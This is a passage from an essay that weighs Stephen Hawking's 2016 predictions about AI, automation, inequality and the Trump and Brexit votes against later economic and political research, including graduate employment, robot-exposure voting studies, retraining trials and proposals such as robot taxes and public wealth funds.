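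But hiring has also slowed in occupations less exposed to AI. In *Aggregate or Structural?*, Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) attribute about half of the fall in the job-finding rate since mid-2023 to workers in these occupations, and call AI exposure "important but not dominant". William Rodgers and Alice Kassens, whose work CIO Dive reported, describe a "low-hire, low-fire" economy in which firms keep their staff but hire few new people. This hurts people looking for a first job, whether or not that job could be automated.

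Two papers about new graduates seem to conflict. Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026), in *Graduating Into Disruption*, measure each university subject's exposure to generative AI by the jobs its graduates usually took before the technology arrived. The Census Bureau's summary of the paper reports that employment among the most exposed new graduates was initially 5 points lower and their earnings 13% lower, partly because they moved into worse-paid sectors. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026, even when they counted people who wanted a job but had stopped looking.

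Both can be right, because Fairlie and Wu compared recent graduates as a whole with older graduates and with young people who had no degree, so trouble in a few subjects could be lost in the average. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop also counts as employed, so their difficulty would show in the earnings figures but not in the unemployment rate. Fairlie and Wu tested for a link with AI exposure by occupation, but the only positive relationship they report is with remote work.

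In November 2026, researchers at the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US made the broadest but least certain estimate, calculating that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its growth from 2005 to 2019 would have produced (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say that interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may account for some of the gap. Other analysts see no AI effect in the totals. *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the Yale Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment in October.

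A fall of 700,000 is about 2% of white-collar jobs. So far AI may have made it harder to enter the middle class through an office job, but people already in those jobs have mostly kept them. This is well short of the job losses "deep into the middle classes" that Hawking thought likely, although the gap for young American workers was still growing in June 2026.

### Caring, creative and supervisory work

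Hawking thought that "only the most caring, creative or supervisory roles" would remain. He has been right about care so far, as healthcare roles are common among the least exposed jobs in the ADP data. But cleaning and manual jobs done mostly by men are also common in that group, and they fit none of his three categories. Language models can do desk work such as drafting a contract, but not physical work such as mending a roof. In 2016 it was natural to expect machines to take physical work first, as they had in factories.

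The evidence on supervision is indirect because the employment figures sort people by age, not by whether they manage anyone. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the most exposed occupations grew by about 10% between late 2022 and June 2026. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI more easily replaces knowledge that people can write down than knowledge they gain through practice, such as how to coach others or settle conflicts. Supervisors have a lot of this practical knowledge, but some managers, such as those who run information systems, are in the most exposed occupations. Today's supervisors also learned their work in the kinds of junior jobs that employers now fill less often.

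Hawking was wrong to include creative work among the jobs he expected to survive automation. Generative AI writes advertising copy, illustrates articles and composes songs, and Humlum and Vestergaard included journalists and marketing staff in their survey because chatbots could do some of those workers' tasks faster. The effects on pay appeared early among freelancers, who have no employer to keep them on. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou (2024) found that on an online marketplace, freelancers in the most affected occupations, such as writing and editing, got 2% fewer jobs and earned about 5% less a month after ChatGPT's release. Designers had similar losses after image generators came out.

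Among creative jobs, Hawking expected only "the most" creative to survive. A well-known novelist may be safer than someone who writes product descriptions, but most people who earn a living from creative work have jobs closer to the latter. In Denmark, chatbot use had not measurably changed the pay of journalists or marketers by the end of 2024, though estimates for single occupations are imprecise.

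### Inequality within countries and between them

Hawking wrote that inequality was widening "around the world", which is wrong if he meant inequality among all the world's people. The economist Branko Milanovic estimates that the global Gini coefficient, which treats everyone on Earth as one population, fell from about 0.7 in 1988 to about 0.6 in 2018. The main reason was growth in China and later India, which brought hundreds of millions of poor people closer to the world average.

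The World Inequality Report 2022 found that income gaps within countries widened between 1980 and 2020, while the gap between the average incomes of rich and poor countries narrowed. Within countries, the average income of the richest tenth rose from 8.5 times that of the poorest half to 15 times. Both gaps remain extreme. According to the 2026 edition, the richest tenth of the world's people receive more than half of all income and own three quarters of all wealth, while the poorest half own 2%.

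The timing does not fit Hawking's account well in the two countries he was writing about. The US Census Bureau's Gini for household income, which uses a different definition from the 0.42 quoted earlier, rose from 0.40 in 1980 to 0.48 in 2014 and was still 0.48 in 2016. US median household income grew by 5.2% in 2015, its first annual rise since 2007. In Britain, the official Gini rose steeply in the 1980s, from about 0.25 to 0.34, but showed no clear trend in the 25 years before the referendum.

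Hawking's claim is better supported if he meant the very rich. The World Inequality Report 2026 finds that the top 0.001%, fewer than 60,000 people, increased their share of the world's wealth from almost 4% in 1995 to over 6%. Economists still dispute how much faster top incomes have grown than others in the United States. Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman find that the top 1%'s share of pre-tax income roughly doubled after 1980. Gerald Auten and David Splinter, who treat unreported income and government benefits differently, find little change in its share after tax.

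The pay gap between high and low earners in America has also narrowed since Hawking wrote. When employers were short of staff after the pandemic, wages rose fastest for the lowest-paid workers. Autor, Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew estimate that this reversed about a third of the gap's growth since 1980.

### How much of it technology explains

The largest estimate of automation's role is again by Acemoglu and Restrepo. In "Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality" (2022), they divided American workers into 500 groups by education, age, sex, ethnicity and country of birth. They estimated how much of each group's work consisted of routine tasks in industries that automated quickly. The groups that lost the most tasks had the worst pay growth, and this pattern accounts for 50% to 70% of the change in the wage structure between 1980 and 2016.

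That supports Hawking's view that machines had been a major cause of inequality by the time he wrote. But the estimate measures pay differences between groups of workers, such as graduates and people who left school early. It does not cover the profits of machine-owners, who were his main concern, or the gap between a chief executive and other graduates of the same age.

Acemoglu and Restrepo tested several rival explanations, including weaker unions, import competition and the market power of large firms, and found that none played a major part. Other researchers disagree, especially about unions. Bruce Western and Jake Rosenfeld (2011) estimate that union decline accounts for a third of the rise in wage inequality among American men between 1973 and 2007, and a fifth of the rise among women. Their figures include the effect on non-union firms, which used to match union pay. Estimates for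 different causes can't simply be added together, because the causes overlap. Being able to automate a job gives a firm more bargaining power against a union, and firms can automate more freely when they have no union.

Cuts in top tax rates are a strong candidate for explaining the rise in the top 1%'s share of income. Piketty, Saez and Stefanie Stantcheva (2014) found that the rich countries that had cut their top tax rates most since the 1960s also had the largest increases in that share, without growing noticeably faster. They argue that lower rates gave executives more reason to bargain for higher pay.

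Market power is harder to separate from technology. Autor and colleagues (2020) found that the labour share fell most in industries where a few "superstar" firms had gained a larger share of sales. Those firms need few workers for each dollar they earn, and Hawking made a similar point about internet platforms.

Inequality has risen by different amounts in places with access to the same technology. According to the World Inequality Report 2018, the top 1% received about 10% of income in both the United States and Western Europe in 1980. By 2016, their share was 20% in the United States and 12% in Western Europe. Differences in technology are unlikely to explain most of that gap, which supports the emphasis on distribution in Hawking's Reddit answer.

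## Whether automation fed the 2016 votes, and whether its gains will be shared

Hawking explained the votes for Trump and Brexit as a reaction by people who saw their livelihoods disappearing while the rich grew richer. He had no voting data to support this, but wrote that there was "no doubt in the minds of commentators" that the votes were a cry of anger from people whose leaders had abandoned them. Researchers have since tested that explanation and still disagree about it.

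### Robots and Trump's victory

In *Political machinery*, Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) looked for a direct link between robots and the American result. They measured exposure to robots in 722 local labour markets from 2011 to 2015, much as Acemoglu and Restrepo had for an earlier period. They then checked whether Trump had improved most on Mitt Romney, the 2012 Republican candidate, in the places that gained the most robots.

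Counties that gained one more robot per thousand workers than others swung 2.0 percentage points further to Trump in 2016. Some of that gap reflects other differences between the counties. Adjusting for unemployment, education, race, factory work, offshoring and Chinese imports reduces it to 1.2 points, and comparing only counties in the same state reduces it to 0.5. The average county swung by 5.9 points and gained about 0.8 robots per thousand workers, so by the lowest estimate, robots account for less than half a point of the average swing.

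A local slump or boom could have affected both robot purchases and votes. Frey and colleagues therefore predicted each area's robot use from the industries it had in 1980, which recent events could not have changed. This raised the estimate to 1.3 points. They used that figure to estimate what Trump's lead in the closest states would have been if robots had spread more slowly.

| Trump's lead, in points | Actual | Robot growth 10% lower | 75% lower | 95% lower |
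|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.22 | −0.20 | −2.92 | −3.75 |
| Wisconsin | 0.76 | 0.66 | −0.05 | −0.26 |
| Pennsylvania | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.15 | −0.01 |

Hillary Clinton needed all three states to win, so the claim that robots decided the election depends on her estimated lead of one hundredth of a percentage point in Pennsylvania. With the estimate of 0.5 instead of 1.3, only Michigan would have changed hands and Trump would still have become president. Fewer than 78,000 votes separated the candidates across the three states, and many other factors could have shifted that number of votes.

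The study also can't show that the people who lost work to robots were the ones who switched to Trump, because it compares places, not individual voters. Carmakers, the biggest buyers of robots, were hiring between 2011 and 2015 as they recovered from the financial crisis. The link between robots and votes may partly reflect older grievances in the towns where robots were used.

### Votes in Europe

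The evidence that robots affect how people vote is stronger in Western Europe, where Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, studied individuals. A person's current job is a poor guide to whether automation has hurt them, since a welder who lost his job to a robot and now drives a van would look unaffected. The researchers instead used each person's age, education and region to estimate which jobs they would probably have held before robots spread. They combined these estimates with how easily machines could do those jobs and how fast the country was adding robots.

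According to Bocconi University, where all three researchers worked, someone more exposed to automation than three quarters of people was 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for a radical-right party than someone more exposed than only a quarter. That gap is large relative to average support for those parties, which was about 5%. More exposed people were also less likely to have a permanent contract and less satisfied with democracy. The link with voting remained after Anelli and colleagues adjusted for hostility to immigrants, traditional values and fear of losing status.

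In a 2019 version of the study, Anelli and his co-authors predicted each country's robot adoption from adoption in other countries, so that the country's own politics or economy could not produce the result. But the measure of exposure still relies on age, education and region, which also affect votes in other ways. Stanig told PsyPost that the study documents one process among many (*Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*). He suspected that people hurt by automation had turned to the right partly because trade unions had declined.

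The best-known economic study of the Brexit vote is about imports, not automation. In *Global Competition and Brexit*, Colantone and Stanig (2018) found that support for Leave was higher in areas where Chinese imports had done more damage to local industry. VoxEU's *Globalisation and Brexit* explains that they compared areas within the same large region so that differences such as Scotland's distinct politics would not distort the result. People responded to the state of their area's economy whatever their own circumstances. The overall number of immigrants in an area made no difference, but the number from countries that had recently joined the EU did.

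Nicoli's *Not so far east* confirmed the result for Chinese imports and found an even larger effect from Central and Eastern European imports. That fits a referendum on the EU, but it also suggests that voters cared about where the competition came from as well as their economic losses from it.

Government cuts are another economic explanation. Thiemo Fetzer (2019) found that support for leaving the EU grew most where welfare cuts after 2010 hit hardest, and calculated that Remain could have won without them. In his July essay, Hawking had also complained about cuts.

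### Status or livelihood

The political scientist Diana Mutz rejects the economic explanation of Trump's victory. In *Status threat, not economic hardship, explains the 2016 presidential vote* (2018), she used surveys of the same Americans from October 2012 and October 2016. Comparing each person's answers over time removes the influence of anything about them that stayed the same, such as where they grew up.

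People who had lost a job or fallen behind in income were no more likely than others to move towards Trump. Those who did move had become more supportive of some groups dominating others, or now found the Republican candidate closer to their views on trade and China, or found the Democrat further from them. Mutz interprets this as status threat, a fear among white Americans that their group is losing its dominance at home and their country is losing its own abroad.

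Trade had the largest effect. The change in the candidates' positions on trade raised the average voter's chance of choosing Trump by almost five percentage points, while the rise in support for group dominance raised it by about one point. Mutz's conclusion therefore depends heavily on treating opposition to trade as a matter of status. The sociologist Stephen Morgan thinks this opposition is at least as much about jobs, since Trump constantly said that trade deals had put workers out of a job.

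In *Status Threat, Material Interests, and the 2016 Presidential Vote*, Morgan (2018) reanalysed Mutz's data, counting trade and China as economic concerns. In the survey that followed the same people over time, economic measures explained 8.5% of the change in how warmly they felt towards the Republican candidate compared with the Democrat. Status measures explained 3.5%, even when they included immigration. In a separate survey from 2016, white people without a degree were 24 points more likely to support Trump than white graduates. Either economic or status concerns could account for most of that gap, and Morgan called the contest between them "probably a tie".

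But most of Morgan's 8.5% seems to come from one question, whether the national economy was improving, which alone explains 7.9%. Household income explains 0.2%. Mutz had already warned that people often judge the economy by whether they like the party in power, so someone who had turned against the Democrats might call the economy bad for that reason. In *Response to Morgan* (2018), she adds that many studies find that people's views on trade have little to do with whether it threatens their own jobs.

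Fiorina (2024) writes of this dispute that "one woman's cultural variable may be another man's economic variable". More surveys of the same kind won't settle it, because a worker can oppose a trade deal for cultural and economic reasons at once.

Neither side's analysis measures automation, and Mutz's survey began in 2012, after most of the fall in factory jobs. Someone who lost a factory job in 2003 and had earned little ever since would show no change between 2012 and 2016. Morgan makes a similar point about people whose incomes stayed low throughout. Hawking also wrote about people who feared for their ability to earn a living, and that fear can spread among people who still have jobs. Mutz's results still count against the simplest version of Hawking's claim, that people lost their jobs and then voted for Trump.

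### Values and the Leave vote

Eric Kaufmann, a political scientist then at Birkbeck, University of London, made a similar case about Brexit two weeks after the referendum, in *It's NOT the economy, stupid* (2016). He pointed out that the class make-up of a district's white British residents explains 58% of the variation in the Leave vote between districts, but class explains only 1% to 2% of the variation in how individuals intended to vote. Someone who guessed a person's vote from their income and class would be right about 54% of the time, only slightly better than chance.

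Views on the death penalty were a much better guide to voting intention, although nobody had campaigned on it. Of those most in favour, 71% intended to vote Leave, compared with 20% of those most opposed. Kaufmann concluded that the vote divided people who value order from people who value openness. After Trump's victory, he argued that personal finances had mattered little in that election either.

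Kaufmann's figures come from 2015, before the campaign, and are better at showing who supported Leave than why support was high enough to win. They are also compatible with the import study. If people react to the decline of their town whatever their own income, a well-paid teacher in a declining town may vote Leave, and individual income will predict very little. *Local economic shocks from globalisation are linked to an increase in authoritarian values* (Ballard-Rosa, Rickard and Scheve, 2021) connects local damage from trade to the attitudes that Kaufmann treats as a rival explanation. Economic decline may therefore have influenced votes partly by changing people's values.

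### Whether AI could have the same effect

The voters in the robot studies are a poor guide to how people will react to AI, which affects more office workers and graduates than robots do. *Technological vulnerability among the higher educated* (2025) challenges the idea that graduates simply gain from new technology. It finds that graduates who feel vulnerable to it have different party preferences from those who don't, and links technological change to support for right-wing populist parties. But people can feel vulnerable without being exposed. Supporters of populist parties may also already be gloomier about their prospects, so their politics could be influencing how vulnerable they feel.

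Among Americans in AI-exposed work, job prospects have worsened most for those in their early twenties. They differ in age and education from the factory workers in the older studies, and those studies don't show that these young workers would turn to the same parties.

### Whether the elite would share

Hawking thought that the elite's reaction mattered more than the votes. He described his life in Cambridge as an "extraordinarily privileged bubble" and said the voters' rejection of elites was surely aimed at him as much as anyone. He admitted that the public had ignored his warning against Brexit.

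In *Inspired by Stephen Hawking’s call to work together* (2016), a page of letters in The Guardian, reader Boris DeWiel called such professions of equality "status markers" that show a person's superiority and require no sacrifice. The complaint is partly fair, since Hawking never said what people like him should give up. His motives are relevant to his remedy, which relied on the elite acting against its own interests, but not to whether machines concentrate wealth.

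The technology writer Vivek Wadhwa agreed with Hawking about the problem but called his remedies "wishful thinking". Wadhwa expected politicians to keep dividing people and the technology industry to deny responsibility. He wanted consumers to use their power, for example by refusing to buy chatbots or have coffee delivered by drone. This seems no more realistic than Hawking's plan. A shopper who avoids a cheaper product pays more and has almost no effect on anyone's job, and a boycott does nothing for people who have already lost their income.

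### What retraining achieves

Retraining was Hawking's most specific remedy, and researchers have tested it many times. In a trial of American federal job programmes, Kenneth Fortson and colleagues (2017) found that people offered money for training earned no more after 30 months than people offered only help with their job search. But many in the second group found training elsewhere, so the trial understates what training can do.

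Programmes that train people for particular jobs in industries that are hiring do better. Lawrence Katz and colleagues (2022) reviewed trials of several and found that they raised earnings by a tenth to a third or more. But the programmes screened applicants carefully and mostly served low-paid workers, so a laid-off accountant might gain less.

Trade Adjustment Assistance, an American programme for workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition, offered the kind of help Hawking had wanted by supporting people financially while they retrained. Benjamin Hyman (2018) compared applicants who happened to get lenient officials with those who got strict ones. Workers accepted onto the programme earned about $50,000 more in total over the next ten years, although the yearly gain had disappeared by the end. The programme did not cover people who lost their jobs to machines, and it stopped accepting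 new groups of workers in July 2022.

So well-designed retraining can help some people, but it is a poor fit for AI's effects so far, because a graduate who never got a first job has no previous job to retrain from.

### Taxes, funds and cash

A tax on robots is the proposal closest to Hawking's concern. In February 2017, Bill Gates suggested that robots that replace workers should be taxed at a similar level. The European Parliament rejected a robot tax that month. In August, South Korea reduced a tax break for companies that invest in automation, a change newspapers called the world's first robot tax. Jeremy Corbyn, then leader of Britain's Labour Party, supported the idea, as did Senator Bernie Sanders in 2025. The World Bank's 2019 development report opposed it, warning of lower productivity and more tax avoidance. Critics also question what would count as a robot, since software such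 as spreadsheets can replace workers too.

American tax law has moved the other way. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo (2020) estimated that the United States taxed labour at more than 25% but equipment and software at only about 5%. In July 2025, Congress permanently allowed firms to deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year they buy it. The deduction encourages investment that can raise wages, but it also makes it cheaper to replace workers with machines.

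Other proposals would give the public a share of the capital. In 2021, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested an annual 2.5% tax on the value of large companies, payable in shares, and a tax at the same rate on the value of privately held land. He estimated that this could pay every American adult $13,500 a year within a decade. Anthropic included public wealth funds in a list of policy ideas in October 2025, and OpenAI proposed such a fund in April 2026. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from an investment fund built on oil revenue since 1982, so the idea is practical, at least on a small scale.

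The United States took one modest step towards wider ownership with its 2025 tax law, under which the government puts $1,000 into an investment account for each child born from 2025 to 2028. Even if that tripled by the child's eighteenth birthday, it would be less than a quarter of one year's payment under Altman's plan. Families can add up to $5,000 a year, so children of richer parents will probably end up with much more.

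Cash payments are easier to test. In a trial that Altman helped to fund, Eva Vivalt and colleagues (2024) gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years. This group worked a little over an hour less a week than people who received $50 a month. The lost hours would matter much less if machines did most of the work.

Some owners have promised to give away much of their wealth. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that all the company's founders had pledged to donate 80% of theirs. Such gifts could be enormous, but the donors decide who receives them, and the pledges give displaced workers no new claim to the money.

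### Lobbying against redistribution

Hawking said machine-owners might lobby against redistribution, and some owners and makers of machines have. Robot makers and their trade association campaigned against robot taxes, calling them an "innovation penalty". American manufacturers lobbied for the full deduction on equipment. Marc Andreessen, whose free-market reply to Hawking appears above, said in 2024 that President Biden's plan to tax the unrealised gains of the very rich had helped persuade him to support Trump.

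The AI industry's best-known political spending goes toward opposing strict state regulation of AI. It comes from Leading the Future, a campaign group that launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million and whose backers include Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A company can oppose safety rules and still support higher taxes on its profits, so this money is not direct evidence for Hawking's prediction. It may still affect redistribution, because the politicians it helps to elect will also vote on taxes.

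OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly suggested ways to share the gains, which is surprising given Hawking's warning about machine-owners. But DeWiel's complaint applies to companies too. A company gives up nothing by endorsing a public wealth fund until legislators propose a specific tax to pay for it.
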